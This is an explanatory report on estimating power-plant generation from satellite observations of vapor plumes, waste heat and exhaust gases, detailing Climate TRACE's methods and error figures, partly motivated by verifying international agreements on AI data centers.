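# Estimating Power Plant Output from Satellites Without National Reports

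## What a power plant shows to a satellite

Researchers can use satellites to estimate how much electricity a power plant produces from the traces it leaves in the surrounding air, land and water. A plant that burns fuel gives off water vapor, heat, nitrogen oxides and carbon dioxide, and satellites can measure signs of all four. Researchers developed most of these methods to track greenhouse gases and air pollution. They can also use the estimates to check a country's electricity accounts, because in principle the methods require no figures from the government or the plant's operator.

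### Why an outsider would want the figure

Most countries do not report generation plant by plant, according to the World Resources Institute's *Estimating Power Plant Generation in the Global Power Plant Database*. Where official energy data do exist, their errors spread to other datasets. Lancellotti, Malof and colleagues reviewed 20 global emissions datasets in *Closing Gaps in Emissions Monitoring with Climate TRACE* (2025) and found self-reported data in every one. Two widely used inventories draw on the International Energy Agency's statistics, so an error in those statistics carries over into both. Agreement between datasets is therefore weaker evidence than it looks.

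Governments can also stop publishing energy data when they choose. In August 2024, Russia's statistics service stopped releasing monthly figures for diesel, fuel oil and other oil products under a government decision, according to Interfax's *Russia completely stops disclosing data on oil product production* (2024). Russia continued to publish electricity totals, and TASS's *Power generation in Russia down 1.5% year on year in 2025* gives 1,194 terawatt-hours (TWh) for that year.

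Artificial intelligence has added a newer reason for making these estimates. Several groups have proposed international agreements to limit the training of the most powerful AI systems, and such limits mean little if a party can secretly run a large data center. One draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025), would use satellites and electricity data, among other things, to look for gaps between declared and actual infrastructure. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) argues that finding hidden capacity is the part of enforcement most likely to fail as the computing power needed for a violation shrinks. It also notes that monitoring power consumption requires the utility's cooperation, while a foreign government can use satellites on its own. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*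 (Parshall, 2026) describes a method that is sound for anyone with access to the meters, which is to compare the electricity entering a branch of the grid with the metered use along it and treat the remainder as possible undeclared load.

A gigawatt is a sensible size to look for because the largest AI sites now draw about that much. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts the largest, the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle, at about 1,037 megawatts (MW) for computing hardware alone. Epoch AI usually adds 20% to 40% for cooling and other equipment at peak. For comparison, the city of San Diego uses about 800 MW on average. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) estimates that 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips need about 130 MW, so a gigawatt would run about 770,000 of them.

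### Where the fuel's energy goes

In a coal or nuclear plant, a boiler or reactor turns water into steam, the steam drives a turbine, and the turbine turns a generator. The spent steam has to condense back into water before pumps can return it to the boiler or reactor. Condensing releases a lot of heat at a temperature too low to be very useful, so the plant has to discharge it.

How much heat a plant gives off depends on its efficiency. The usual measure of efficiency is the heat rate. In *What is the efficiency of different types of power plants?*, the US Energy Information Administration (EIA) defines this as the fuel energy, in British thermal units (Btu), that a plant uses per kilowatt-hour of electricity. A kilowatt-hour equals 3,412 Btu, so dividing 3,412 by the heat rate gives the efficiency. For 2015, EIA's *Average Tested Heat Rates by Prime Mover and Energy Source* lists 10,059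 Btu for American coal-fired steam plants and 10,458 for nuclear ones, or efficiencies of 34% and 33%. Gas-fired combined-cycle plants, which use the hot exhaust of a gas turbine to raise steam for a second turbine, needed 7,655 Btu, or 45%. The best new ones reach about 60%.

More efficient plants leave fainter traces for a satellite to detect per unit of electricity. A coal plant that delivers 1 gigawatt (GW) at 34% efficiency burns fuel at a rate of 2.9 GW and sheds 1.9 GW as heat. A combined-cycle plant at 60% efficiency sheds only about 0.7 GW while delivering the same electricity.

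Plants also release waste heat in different ways. A coal plant sends some of it up the stack with the exhaust and most of it out through the condenser. A nuclear plant burns nothing, so nearly all its waste heat passes through the cooling system. A gas turbine without a steam stage has no condenser, so its heat leaves with the exhaust. Cooling equipment varies too. The dataset behind *Power Plant Classification from Remote Imaging with Deep Learning* (2021) contains 225 thermal plants with a listed cooling method. Of these, 90 draw water from a river, lake or sea and return it warmer, 84 have tall natural draft towers in which warm air rises unaided, 22 have towers with fans, and 29 use air cooling.

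Natural draft towers produce the most recognizable of the four signals, a white plume. Water vapor is invisible, but when warm, wet air from the tower meets colder air outside, it forms droplets that reflect sunlight to the satellite's camera. An image therefore shows the extent and brightness of the cloud, but not how much water evaporated. On a hot, dry day, a plant at full power may produce almost no visible plume. Wet flue gas desulfurization (FGD), a treatment that removes sulfur dioxide from exhaust, can produce a similar plume at the stack because it leaves the gas saturated with water.

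Measuring heat requires a different instrument, which records the infrared radiation that surfaces emit. Analysts use this to calculate a temperature, but they can't determine how fast a plant is releasing heat from temperature alone, because the same discharge that warms a small cooling pond by several degrees may be hard to detect in a tidal estuary.

The two gases are harder to see but more directly tied to combustion. Each absorbs particular wavelengths of light, so researchers can estimate how much of the gas sunlight has passed through by measuring the spectrum of light reflected from the ground with a spectrometer. The result, called a column, is the amount of gas above one spot, from the ground to the top of the atmosphere or through a layer of it. Nitrogen oxides (NOx) form in hot flames, mostly as nitric oxide, part of which turns into nitrogen dioxide (NO2) as the plume mixes with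 ozone in the air. Satellites measure only the NO2. Because NO2 disappears within hours, the background stays low and a plume stands out.

Carbon dioxide (CO2) has the strongest physical link to the amount of fuel burned, because emissions follow the carbon in the fuel almost exactly. But a plant's plume adds only a little to the large amount of CO2 already in the air column, and forests, soils and oceans keep changing that amount. Nuclear plants emit neither gas when they generate electricity, and hydroelectric, wind and solar plants produce none of the four signals.

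### From a signal to megawatt-hours

Capacity is the most power a plant can produce at a given moment, in megawatts. Generation is the electricity it produces over a period, in megawatt-hours (MWh) or, for large plants and countries, terawatt-hours (one million MWh each). The capacity factor is generation divided by what the plant would have produced at full capacity for the whole period. Load is the power that one or more users draw.

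A 1 GW plant running at full output for all 8,760 hours of the year generates 8.76 TWh. If it burns gas and emits 0.4 tonnes of CO2 per MWh (an assumed but reasonable figure), it releases 400 tonnes an hour, or about 3.5 million tonnes a year. Its annual output equals only 0.7% of the generation that Russia reported for 2025, so a method for detecting a hidden load of that size has to estimate the national total with similar precision.

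Analysts have two ways of turning a signal into electricity. One starts from signs of activity, such as a vapor plume or a warm outfall, and uses them to estimate how hard the plant is running:

generation = capacity factor × capacity × hours

*Estimating Carbon Dioxide Emissions from Power Plant Water Vapor Plumes* (Couture et al., 2024) describes models trained on satellite images paired with reported generation. They estimate a plant's capacity factor at the moment of each image, and a further model combines the images into a 30-day estimate. The method is part of Climate TRACE, a coalition that publishes emissions estimates for individual sites worldwide. Converting the capacity factor to output requires the plant's capacity from another source, and a 10% error in that capacity produces a 10% error in the estimated output.

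Estimating a plant's output requires a signal of how much it is running, because capacity alone doesn't determine output. The American combined-cycle fleet ran at a capacity factor of 40% in 2008 and 57% in 2022, according to EIA's *Natural gas combined-cycle power plants increased utilization with improved technology* (2023). At those rates, a 1 GW plant would generate 3.5 and 5.0 TWh a year, and its buildings would look the same in both cases.

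The other way starts from a gas. Analysts measure the emission rate and divide by the emission factor, the mass of gas emitted per MWh:

generation = emission rate × hours ÷ emission factor

A plant that emits 400 tonnes of CO2 per hour, at 0.4 tonnes per MWh, is producing 1,000 MW. This calculation depends on the right emission factor but doesn't require the plant's capacity. If the plant actually burned coal and emitted 0.9 tonnes per MWh, the same 400 tonnes per hour would correspond to only 444 MW.

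The emission factor for NOx is far less stable because it depends on how the plant treats its exhaust. *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space* (Gauld, Varon and colleagues, 2026) estimated that the private gas plant in Mississippi that powers Colossus 2, a data center with a computing demand of nearly 1 GW, emitted about 870 kilograms of NOx an hour. The plant's permit implied 47 kilograms an hour because it was based on turbines with selective catalytic reduction (SCR), which removes most NOx, but most of the turbines on the site had none. Dividing the satellite estimate by the permit's emission factor would therefore have overstated the plant's output by more than ten times.

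Official figures complicate both routes slightly because they often give net generation, which excludes the electricity a plant uses for its own pumps, fans and pollution controls. Vapor, heat and exhaust come from all the fuel burned, including the fuel used to generate that electricity. At a coal plant, the gap between gross and net generation is several percent, well above the 0.7% just mentioned, so a comparison with official totals requires knowing whether they are net or gross.

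### Two kinds of satellite

Some satellites photograph a site in detail. Planet Labs' PlanetScope constellation has pixels about 3 meters across and covers most places daily. The European Sentinel-2 satellites have pixels of 10 to 60 meters and return every five days. The American Landsat 8 has pixels of 30 meters in visible light and 100 meters in thermal infrared, and it returns every 16 days. An analyst can pick out a single cooling tower in these images, but the cameras cannot measure NO2 or CO2.

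Instruments that measure gases have to divide the light into very narrow bands, which leaves little light in each, so they usually collect it from a much larger patch of ground. NASA's TEMPO, which measures NO2 over North America, has pixels of 2 by 4.5 kilometers, each covering as much ground as a million PlanetScope pixels. Neighboring sources blur together at that scale. Another gas plant stands about 1.5 kilometers from the one that powers Colossus 2, and Gauld and colleagues could ignore it only because a continuous emission monitoring system (CEMS) in its stack measured about 20 kilograms of NOx an hour.

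A satellite's orbit determines how often it can measure a plant. TEMPO is geostationary, meaning it stays above one point on the equator, so it can scan the same region hourly but never sees the rest of the globe. Satellites in low orbit cover the whole planet but observe each place less often. NASA's OCO-2, which measures CO2, has a revisit time of 16 days, according to *Improving Power Plant CO2 Emission Estimation with Deep Learning and Satellite/Simulated Data* (2025), and it observes only a narrow strip on each overpass. Couture and colleagues cite an earlier study that used OCO-2 to examine 14 large plants and obtained only 20 usable snapshots between 2014 and 2018.

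Cloud blocks many of the remaining observations. Sentinel-2 passes over a given site about 73 times a year. If cloud spoils 60% of those passes, 29 are left, or one usable image every 12 or 13 days on average, and in many climates the cloudy passes cluster in one season. Plume images and gas column measurements also need reflected sunlight, so they don't work at night, although thermal infrared does in principle. Landsat 8 and Sentinel-2 pass between about 10:00 and 10:30 in the morning, and PlanetScope between 7:30 and 11:30, so a gas plant that idles while solar panels are generating and runs hard in the evening will look less busy than it is.

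### Random error and shared error

A random error is as likely to be high as low, so averaging reduces it. In gas measurements it usually comes from the wind speed, which is multiplied by the amount of gas in a plume to calculate the emission rate. Gauld and colleagues estimated the random error of a single TEMPO pass at more than 50% in some cases, and reduced it to below 20% by averaging over several months.

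Gauld and colleagues also found an error that averaging did not reduce. When they tested the method on seven American power plants with instruments in their stacks, the satellite estimates were too low at every plant, by 44% on average. An error that pushes many estimates in the same direction is called a shared error. The morning overpass can cause another one if gas plants across a whole country reduce their output at that hour. Gauld and colleagues corrected theirs by scaling the estimates up to match the stack readings. This is reasonable, but it brings reported data back into a method whose appeal was that it didn't need them.

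Whether errors are independent or shared matters most when someone adds up the output of many plants. Suppose that 100 plants each have a typical error of 1 TWh. The error on the total is about 10 TWh (√100 × 1 TWh) if the errors are independent, because they partly cancel, but 100 TWh if they are entirely shared.

Published studies mostly report accuracy as the root mean square error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared error across plants, which gives large errors more weight. Errors of 1, 1, 1 and 5 TWh average 2 TWh but have an RMSE of about 2.6 TWh. Couture and colleagues report an RMSE of 1.75 TWh for annual generation, from 236 plants in 17 countries over four years. That is a fifth of what a 1 GW plant generates if it runs at full power all year, but one cannot tell from the RMSE alone how much of the error would cancel in a national total.

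## Estimating output from vapor plumes

The most thoroughly tested plume method, which Climate TRACE uses, has an error of 1.75 TWh per plant. The idea is a few years older than that method. In 2018 Carbon Tracker, a financial think tank, published *Nowhere to Hide*, which reported on a trial that used satellite images to estimate the capacity factors of coal plants. It wanted the figures for investors. A plant earns most of its revenue by selling electricity, and outside the US and the EU investors often can't find out how much it sells.

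Carbon Tracker tested its models on American and European plants, where it could compare them with reported data, and reported an "average precision" of 91% for the US and 92% for the EU. Its *40% of China's coal power stations are losing money* then applied the models to China's fleet of more than 1,000 coal plants and concluded that two-fifths of the fleet was unprofitable. The two percentages are hard to use because they describe results "aggregated at local levels", so errors at individual plants may have partly canceled out, and because they don't translate into a typical error in capacity factor. The tests also took place in the regions where investors needed the estimates least. Carbon Tracker also found that accuracy depended strongly on the number of cloud-free images, the type of cooling and the size of the plant, which was more useful for later work.

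Climate TRACE began with a 2019 Google.org grant to WattTime and TransitionZero to monitor power plants from space, according to WattTime's *Climate TRACE*. *Towards Tracking the Emissions of Every Power Plant on the Planet* (Couture, O'Connor and colleagues, 2020) describes the first models, which were meant only to determine from a single image whether a plant was on or off. The Climate TRACE coalition now publishes emissions data every month and released its September 2026 figures on November 24.

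### Marking the towers and labeling the images

The full method, described in *Estimating Carbon Dioxide Emissions from Power Plant Water Vapor Plumes*, starts by merging several inventories into a list of plants with each one's location, capacity, fuel, cooling system and pollution controls. The team then looked up each site in OpenStreetMap, a free map that anyone can edit. They confirmed that they had the right plant and marked by hand every natural draft tower and every stack with FGD.

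Neural networks classify plants as on or off much more accurately when given only the marked structures. In 2020, Couture and colleagues gave one network a square of 1.5 by 1.5 kilometers around each plant with cooling towers, and another only small patches around the marked structures. On Sentinel-2 images, the first had a mean average precision of 0.68 and the second 0.81, where a perfect classifier scores 1 and one that always outputs "on" scores about 0.5. Most of what surrounds a cooling tower, such as pale roofs and passing clouds, is unrelated to how much electricity the plant is making.

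The team also labeled each image with the capacity factor the plant reported at that moment. They used PlanetScope, Sentinel-2 and Landsat 8 images from 2015 to 2022 and matched them to hourly or more frequent generation data from the US, Europe and Australia. They dropped any image without a generation figure from the hour before, because output can change a lot in a few hours. They counted a plant as on if it was running above 5% of capacity. India publishes only daily figures for its plants, so the team could use Indian plants to test the longer averages but not to train the models.

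*Estimating Carbon Dioxide Emissions from Power Plant Water Vapor Plumes* notes that a couple of hundred of the matched images showed an obvious plume when reported generation was zero. Either the report was wrong or the plant had only just changed its output. The team left these images out of the training data.

Several filters then reduced the dataset:

- **Size and fuel.** A training plant needed at least 500 MW of capacity, at least half of it coal. Large coal plants tend to produce clearer plumes, and they matter most for emissions.
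- **Equipment.** For the tower models, natural draft towers had to provide at least 70% of the plant's cooling. For the stack models, wet FGD had to serve all of the coal capacity and at least 90% of generation. Otherwise, part of the plant could run without adding to the plume.
- **Cloud.** Clouds could cover less than 20% of the plant. A stricter limit would have removed many of the best images, because cloud-detection software often classifies a large plume as cloud.
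- **Weather, for stacks only.** The team excluded images taken at 14°C or above with relative humidity of 26% or less, at 24°C or above with humidity of 36% or less, and at 32°C or above whatever the humidity. In warm, dry air, a stack at full power may look idle. Tower plumes are bigger and last longer, so the team did not filter them.

This left 74 plants for the tower models and 99 for the stack models, with some plants in both groups.

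The team also removed plants from training if they reported running but repeatedly showed little or no stack plume, which probably inflates the published accuracy a little. Such a plant may not be using its FGD, or the inventory may list a dry system as wet. The same check isn't possible for plants without reported generation, so the team looked for stacks that never showed a plume, either in the models' output or in 100 random images, and for sites where the towers steamed but the stacks didn't. That should catch a plant that never runs its FGD, but it could easily miss one that runs it half the time.

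### From one image to a monthly average

Two kinds of model estimate output from the marked patches. One kind, gradient-boosted decision trees, uses a long series of simple decision rules, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones. These models work from summary statistics, such as the average brightness of the pixels around a tower and how much it varies. White buildings could be mistaken for plumes in these statistics, so the team also made a background image of each site from the median of 32 random pictures and subtracted it, leaving mostly what changes from day to day.

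The other kind, the convolutional neural network, learns visual patterns directly from the pixels. A hundred plants is a small number to learn from, so the team took networks that other researchers had trained on satellite images and adapted them to plumes. If a plant has several towers, the network processes each patch separately and combines the results in a weighted sum.

Both kinds produce an "on" score between 0 and 1 and an estimate of the capacity factor. The team trained separate versions for towers and stacks and for each satellite, which makes 16 combinations.

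These are estimates for single moments, at irregular intervals. A second model combines them into an average capacity factor for the past 30 days. It is a linear regression with a penalty that pushes the weights of unhelpful inputs to zero. Its inputs include plain averages of the single-image estimates, the share of images in which the plant appears to be on, and an average that gives each image a weight:

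weight = 2 × |on score − 0.5|

An image with an "on" score of 0.95 gets a weight of 0.9, while an ambiguous one with a score of 0.55 gets 0.1.

The team calculated these inputs over the past 30, 60 and 180 days for towers. For stacks, which have fewer usable images, the longest window was 365 days. Long windows make the estimate steadier but slower to respond. If a plant doubled its output in March, images from the previous autumn would still influence the March figure. When a window had no usable images, the team used the average value from the training plants, which comes close to assuming that the plant behaves like a typical American or European one.

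The last step is to multiply by capacity and hours. If a plant has both towers and FGD stacks, the tower estimate gets twice the weight of the stack estimate because it is more accurate.

### One plant, from image to terawatt-hours

Bełchatów in Poland, Europe's largest thermal power plant, burns coal and has both natural draft towers and FGD stacks. Climate TRACE's *Bełchatów Power Station* (2024) gives its capacity as 5,030 MW. The following example uses this real capacity with invented model outputs.

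Suppose that a PlanetScope satellite photographs the plant on a clear January morning. The tower models return an on score of 0.98 and a capacity factor of 0.74, so the image gets a weight of 0.96. Over the month the satellites collect perhaps 15 more usable images, some with smaller plumes. From these and the older images, the second model estimates a 30-day capacity factor of 0.70. The stack models, working from fainter plumes, arrive at 0.55. The combined estimate is

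(2 × 0.70 + 0.55) ÷ 3 = 0.65

and generation over the 30 days is

0.65 × 5,030 MW × 720 hours = 2.35 TWh

If the capacity factor also averages 0.65 over the year, annual generation comes to 0.65 × 5,030 MW × 8,760 hours, or 28.6 TWh.

In tests on European plants that the models had not been trained on, estimates of the annual capacity factor had an RMSE of 0.12. At a plant the size of Bełchatów, that corresponds to 5.3 TWh, as much as a 600 MW load uses in a year. The estimate can show that Bełchatów was busy, and Climate TRACE puts its 30-day capacity factor above 60% throughout 2022. But the error at this one plant could hide a load of several hundred megawatts.

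The inventory can also introduce error. One of Bełchatów's units, of about 370 MW, closed in 2019. An inventory that still included it would add 2.1 TWh to the annual estimate in this example, and an analyst could not detect the mistake from the plume.

Before publishing its figures, Climate TRACE blends the plume estimate for each plant with the average capacity factor for the plant's region and fuel, which comes from country-level data. This smooths out some errors, but it also means the published number is not purely a satellite estimate.

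### How the estimates compared with reported output

The team divided the map into cells of one degree of latitude by one degree of longitude and assigned all the plants in each cell to one of four groups. They trained the models on two groups, used the third to adjust the settings and tested on the fourth, then rotated the groups until each had served as the test group. This kept images of the same plant from appearing in both training and testing, which could have let a model do well just by recognizing the plant and reproducing its usual output. Grouping neighboring plants also prevented the models from benefiting from weather shared by training and test plants.

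The team ran a second test on plants it had not used for training. Some were American, European and Australian plants that had failed the strict filters, for example because they were too small or used a mixture of cooling systems. The others were in India and Türkiye.

For a single PlanetScope or Sentinel-2 image, the RMSE of the estimated capacity factor was 0.20 to 0.22 for towers and 0.26 to 0.30 for stacks. Landsat 8 did worse on towers, at 0.24 to 0.27. Always guessing the training average would give 0.34, so one image of a stack improves the estimate only modestly. PlanetScope's finer pixels brought no clear gain over Sentinel-2's, which suggests that 10-meter resolution is enough. PlanetScope's advantage is that it passes over every day.

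Determining whether a plant was on or off was easier, at least for plants similar to those in training. On PlanetScope and Sentinel-2 images, the tower models scored 0.93 to 0.96 on this task in the first test. At 42 plants outside the training set, they scored only 0.74 to 0.78, although their capacity factor errors hardly changed.

The 30-day averages were more accurate than the single-image estimates. Their RMSE was 0.15 for towers and 0.20 for stacks in the first test, and 0.20 for towers at 104 plants outside the training set. The estimates for those 104 plants were also too low by 0.075 on average, a bias that barely appeared in the first test.

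Averaging reduced the error less than the number of images would suggest. For one group of plants, *Estimating Carbon Dioxide Emissions from Power Plant Water Vapor Plumes* reports a mean of 836 observations per plant over four years, or about 17 a month. If the errors were independent, averaging 17 images would reduce an error of 0.20 to about 0.05. Instead it stayed at 0.15 or more, and even over a full year the RMSE was 0.12 in Europe and 0.17 in the US. This comparison is rough because a plant's output also varies between images, but it suggests that much of the error persists across images of the same plant. For example, a plant's towers may consistently produce less visible vapor than most at the same output. A persistent error biases estimates of how much a plant generates, but it has less effect on comparisons of the same plant between seasons.

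The annual RMSE of 1.75 TWh combines groups of plants with quite different results. The table below compares the plume estimates for 2019 to 2022 with those from a simpler method, which multiplies each plant's capacity by the average capacity factor for its fuel and country, taken from published statistics. A negative average error means the plume estimates were too low on average.

| Plants tested | Number | RMSE, plume models (TWh) | RMSE, national averages (TWh) | Average error, plume models (TWh) |
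|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, first test | 78 | 1.68 | 2.99 | +0.06 |
| Europe, first test | 59 | 1.38 | 2.43 | +0.35 |
| Australia, first test | 7 | 2.05 | 2.19 | −1.46 |
| US, outside training set | 6 | 2.92 | 3.90 | −0.66 |
| Europe, outside training set | 27 | 1.39 | 1.27 | −0.55 |
| Australia, outside training set | 1 | 1.12 | 0.94 | −0.49 |
| India | 50 | 2.12 | 2.58 | −1.38 |
| Türkiye | 8 | 2.08 | 2.80 | −0.94 |

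The plume models clearly beat national averages in the first American and European tests, but not at the European plants outside the training set. The results from India best indicate how the models would do in an unfamiliar country, because India has 50 test plants and none of its data was used in training. The RMSE there was not much higher than in the US, but a large part of it came from underestimates.

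The models underestimated Indian capacity factors by only 0.03 on average. At a 2 GW plant, that would be about 0.5 TWh a year, well below the 1.38 TWh in the table. The most likely explanation is that the models underestimated the largest plants by much more than the others. None of the 236 test plants is in China or Russia, though the team applied the models to plants in both countries.

*Employing Deep Learning to Quantify Power Plant Greenhouse Gas Emissions* (Jain, 2022) estimates output without a list of plant capacities. Its models outline the plume in a single Sentinel-2 image, classify the plant's fuel and then estimate output directly. At European plants excluded from training, the estimates accounted for 85% of the variation in output. This score isn't directly comparable with the Climate TRACE results because the two measure different things. Much of the variation between plants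 comes from their size and type, and the fuel classification influenced Jain's estimates more than any other input. A model could therefore score well by identifying large coal plants, even if it couldn't distinguish a plant running at 60% of capacity from one running at 80%.

### Plants that run hard

The worst results came from three Turkish plants with FGD stacks. The single-image estimates of their capacity factors were too low by 0.30 to 0.41 on average, and several models did no better than guessing the training average. According to *Estimating Carbon Dioxide Emissions from Power Plant Water Vapor Plumes*, the likely reason is that the three plants ran at about 0.8 of capacity, while the stack plants in the training set averaged 0.4 in Europe and 0.5 in the US. Across these three plants and one in India, the 30-day average estimates had an RMSE of 0.32 and were too low by 0.25. Four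 plants are too few to establish how large the error usually is.

The Australian results fit the same pattern, though. Australian plants also run at higher capacity factors than most of the training plants, and the estimated annual capacity factors for the seven in the first test were 0.12 too low.

When a plume is ambiguous, a model that minimizes squared error tends to give an estimate between what the plume suggests and the average of the training plants, because that estimate has the lowest expected error. Suppose the average is 0.45 and a model recovers half of any departure from it. A plant running at 0.85 then gets an estimate of 0.65, and one running at 0.25 gets 0.35. These errors partly cancel in a mixed group of plants, but in a country where most plants run at high output, nearly all the estimates will be low.

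The same tendency makes changes look smaller. In this example, a plant that went from 0.65 to 0.85 would appear to go only from 0.55 to 0.65. This is a weakness in a search for hidden load, because a country that powers a new data center from existing coal plants has to run them harder.

### Hot weather and mid-morning images

Hot or dry weather also lowers the estimates. Couture and colleagues found in 2020 that their models often classified running plants as off when temperatures were high or humidity was low. The later tower models have no weather filter, so a plume that shrinks on a hot day can lower the estimate.

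The filter removes misleading images of stacks but does not replace them. Where the temperature passes 32°C by mid-morning all summer, it discards every summer image of a stack, so the July estimate has to rely on images from cooler months or on the training averages. If air conditioning raises the plant's output to its highest level of the year in July, the estimate will probably miss the peak.

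A stack plume can also disappear because the operator has turned off the FGD. The plant can generate just as much electricity without it, so the models will underestimate the plant's output. A steam plant can't run without cooling, which makes cooling towers the more dependable signal, even apart from the size of their plumes.

All three sets of images cluster around 11 a.m. local time, so they don't show how output varies over the day and night. The second model can partly correct for this because its training data include reported output from all hours, so it can learn how a morning snapshot relates to a 30-day average. But 93% of the training plants are in the US and Europe, so the correction fits the daily patterns there and may not fit those elsewhere.

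For example, suppose a coal plant runs at 50% of capacity for the eight sunniest hours, when solar power is plentiful, and at 90% for the other sixteen. Its true average is 77%, but the images would give an estimate of 50%. A model trained on such plants would learn to add 27 percentage points. In a country with little solar power, where a plant might run at 50% around the clock, the same correction would produce an estimate of 77%. If instead the training plants ran steadily and the other plants cut their output in sunny hours, the model would underestimate the other plants' output. Real training data are more mixed, and *Estimating Carbon Dioxide Emissions from Power Plant Water Vapor Plumes* lists the problem without quantifying it.

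More images taken at the same hour won't show how a plant's output varies over the rest of the day. In 2020 Couture and colleagues were experimenting with satellites that pass at other times and with radar, which works at night. The later models still rely on daytime pictures. Analysts would have to update even a perfect correction for today's daily patterns as countries add solar panels and their coal plants change when they run.

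### Mechanical-draft towers and newer error figures

Plumes from mechanical-draft towers, which use fans, disperse quickly, so the 2020 models performed poorly on these towers, especially in unfavorable weather. The 2024 models excluded them. Climate TRACE has since added them, according to Lancellotti and colleagues, and by 2026 the method applied to plants responsible for about 43% of the CO2 from fossil-fuel power generation.

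Lancellotti and colleagues also give a newer accuracy figure, an average error of 1.25 million tonnes of CO2 a year across 7,163 sites in the power sector. The 2024 models had an RMSE of 2.18 million tonnes at 207 plants, but the plume estimates haven't necessarily improved by that much. An RMSE is usually higher than an average error for the same estimates. The newer figure also includes plants without a usable plume, for which Climate TRACE uses national average capacity factors. Small plants lower the average too, because a plant that emits half a million tonnes is unlikely to have an error of two million. The newer figure therefore gives little idea of how well the method works on mechanical-draft towers.

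The error in a CO2 estimate is also not a reliable measure of the error in a generation estimate, because an emission factor that is too high can offset a generation estimate that is too low and make the CO2 figure look accurate. At 24 Indian plants with emissions data, the 2024 estimates of CO2 were slightly too high, by an average of 0.33 million tonnes a year, while the estimates of generation at the 50 Indian test plants were too low, though the two groups of plants are not identical.

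## Estimating output from waste heat

Plants that take their cooling water from a river, lake or sea have no cooling tower, so there is no plume for a model to use. If such a plant is nuclear, it produces only one of the four signals, the warm water it discharges.

The heat a steam plant discharges is closely related to the electricity it generates, so measuring that heat is in principle one of the most direct ways to estimate output. However, it is difficult to convert a surface temperature into a rate of heat release. Researchers have estimated that rate with some success using cameras on the ground and on boats, but with satellites they have mostly been able to determine only whether a plant was running.

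### From infrared light to temperature

Every surface emits infrared radiation, and a warmer surface emits more. A thermal sensor records the radiance, which is the radiation reaching it from one direction in a narrow range of wavelengths:

measured radiance = t × [e × B(T) + (1 − e) × sky radiance] + air radiance

B(T) is the radiation a perfect emitter at temperature T would give off. The emissivity, e, is the fraction of this that the real surface emits, and t is the fraction that gets through the atmosphere. The surface also reflects some radiation from the sky, and the air adds some of its own. An analyst estimates e, t and these two additions, solves for B(T) and calculates the temperature.

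Water has a high and fairly constant emissivity, but the emissivity of building materials varies. *Operational Cooling Tower Model (CTTool v1.0)* (Aleman and Garrett, 2015) cites measurements of 0.95 for the wooden deck of one cooling tower and 0.98 for the plastic and metal deck of another. Near 20°C, each 1% error in emissivity shifts the calculated temperature by roughly 0.6°C, so using one deck's emissivity for the other would cause an error of almost 2°C.

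The atmosphere can cause larger errors. In *Assessment of MTI Water Temperature Thermal Discharge Retrievals with Ground Truth*, Pendergast and Kurzeja compared satellite temperatures with buoy readings in the sea off the Pilgrim nuclear plant in Massachusetts. They estimated the daytime error at 2.7 to 3.4°C for individual buoys and 1.7 to 2.7°C for the open-water buoys combined. Temperature differences within one image should be more accurate, because neighboring pixels share much of the atmospheric error.

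Pixel size matters because each pixel gives a single temperature for everything inside it. If a 30-meter-wide channel of water crosses a 100-meter pixel and is 10°C warmer than the land on either side, the pixel looks only about 3°C warmer than one containing only land.

Landsat 8 and 9 have thermal pixels of about that size, and between them they pass over a site every eight days. NASA's ECOSTRESS, an instrument on the International Space Station, has pixels of about 70 meters. It returns every few days at different times of day, so it doesn't only image plants in mid-morning, but the station's orbit doesn't reach high latitudes. The satellite that Pendergast and Kurzeja tested, the US Department of Energy's experimental Multispectral Thermal Imager (MTI), had thermal pixels of 20 meters. Over about two years it collected only 10 to 33 good, cloud-free images of each of five American nuclear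 plants, according to Garrett's *Monitoring Waste Heat Rejection to the Environment via Remote Sensing*.

Commercial satellites offer much finer detail. SatVu's marketing piece *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* (2026) advertises a resolution of 3.5 meters. SatVu's first satellite failed in December 2023 after about six months in orbit, so an inspector relying on it would have had a short record.

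### From heat to electricity

For a plant of known efficiency, the heat that reaches the cooling system is

heat rejected = electricity × (1 − efficiency) ÷ efficiency − heat lost up the stack

A 1 GW reactor at 33% efficiency has no stack losses, so it rejects about 2 GW of heat (1 GW × 0.67 ÷ 0.33) through its condenser. A typical 1 GW coal plant sheds 1.9 GW, of which about 1.6 GW reaches the condenser, assuming 12% of the fuel's energy leaves with the exhaust.

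An analyst can estimate a reactor's output from its waste heat by assuming an efficiency. Comanche Peak in Texas has two reactors of 1,200 MW each and discharges about 4,500 MW of waste heat, which implies an efficiency of 35%. An analyst who measured the heat perfectly but assumed an efficiency of 33% would estimate the plant's output at 2,220 MW instead of 2,400 MW, an error of 8%.

Converting waste heat to electrical output is less reliable for other plants. In a combined-cycle gas plant, only the steam turbine has a condenser, so the heat in the cooling water depends on how the operator divides generation between the gas and steam turbines. A plant that sells steam to a factory sends some of its heat there instead of into the cooling water. A reactor run to make plutonium may release a lot of heat while supplying little electricity.

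There is also a second equation, for the water itself:

heat rejected = density × specific heat × water flow × temperature rise

A plant can carry away 2 GW of waste heat by warming 48 cubic meters of water per second by 10°C, or 96 cubic meters per second by 5°C. A satellite might measure the temperature rise, but not the flow of water through the pipes. Sobecki, Garrett and colleagues (2023) therefore rule out calculating waste heat remotely from water flow and temperature rise in *Assessment of Mechanical Draft Cooling Tower Thermal Emissions from Visual Images*. Their model uses the air leaving the tower instead.

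### Warm water in a river or the sea

Flow is easier to estimate if the analyst has the plant's design documents, because cooling pumps often run at a constant rate. The analyst could then multiply the design flow by the temperature difference between the intake and the outfall. If the true difference is 10°C, an error of 2°C would make the heat estimate wrong by 20%. The intake temperature may be hard to measure, because a thermal sensor measures only the top fraction of a millimeter of water and an intake can be well below the surface, as it is at Pilgrim.

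The other option is to work from the whole plume. If a warmed patch of sea loses 40 watts per square meter for each degree above its natural temperature, a plume that averages 2°C above that temperature must cover 25 square kilometers to release 2 GW to the air. But tides and waves mix most of a coastal plant's heat into deeper water before it can escape to the air. So the analyst has to simulate the currents in three dimensions and adjust the plant's assumed heat output until the simulated plume matches the image.

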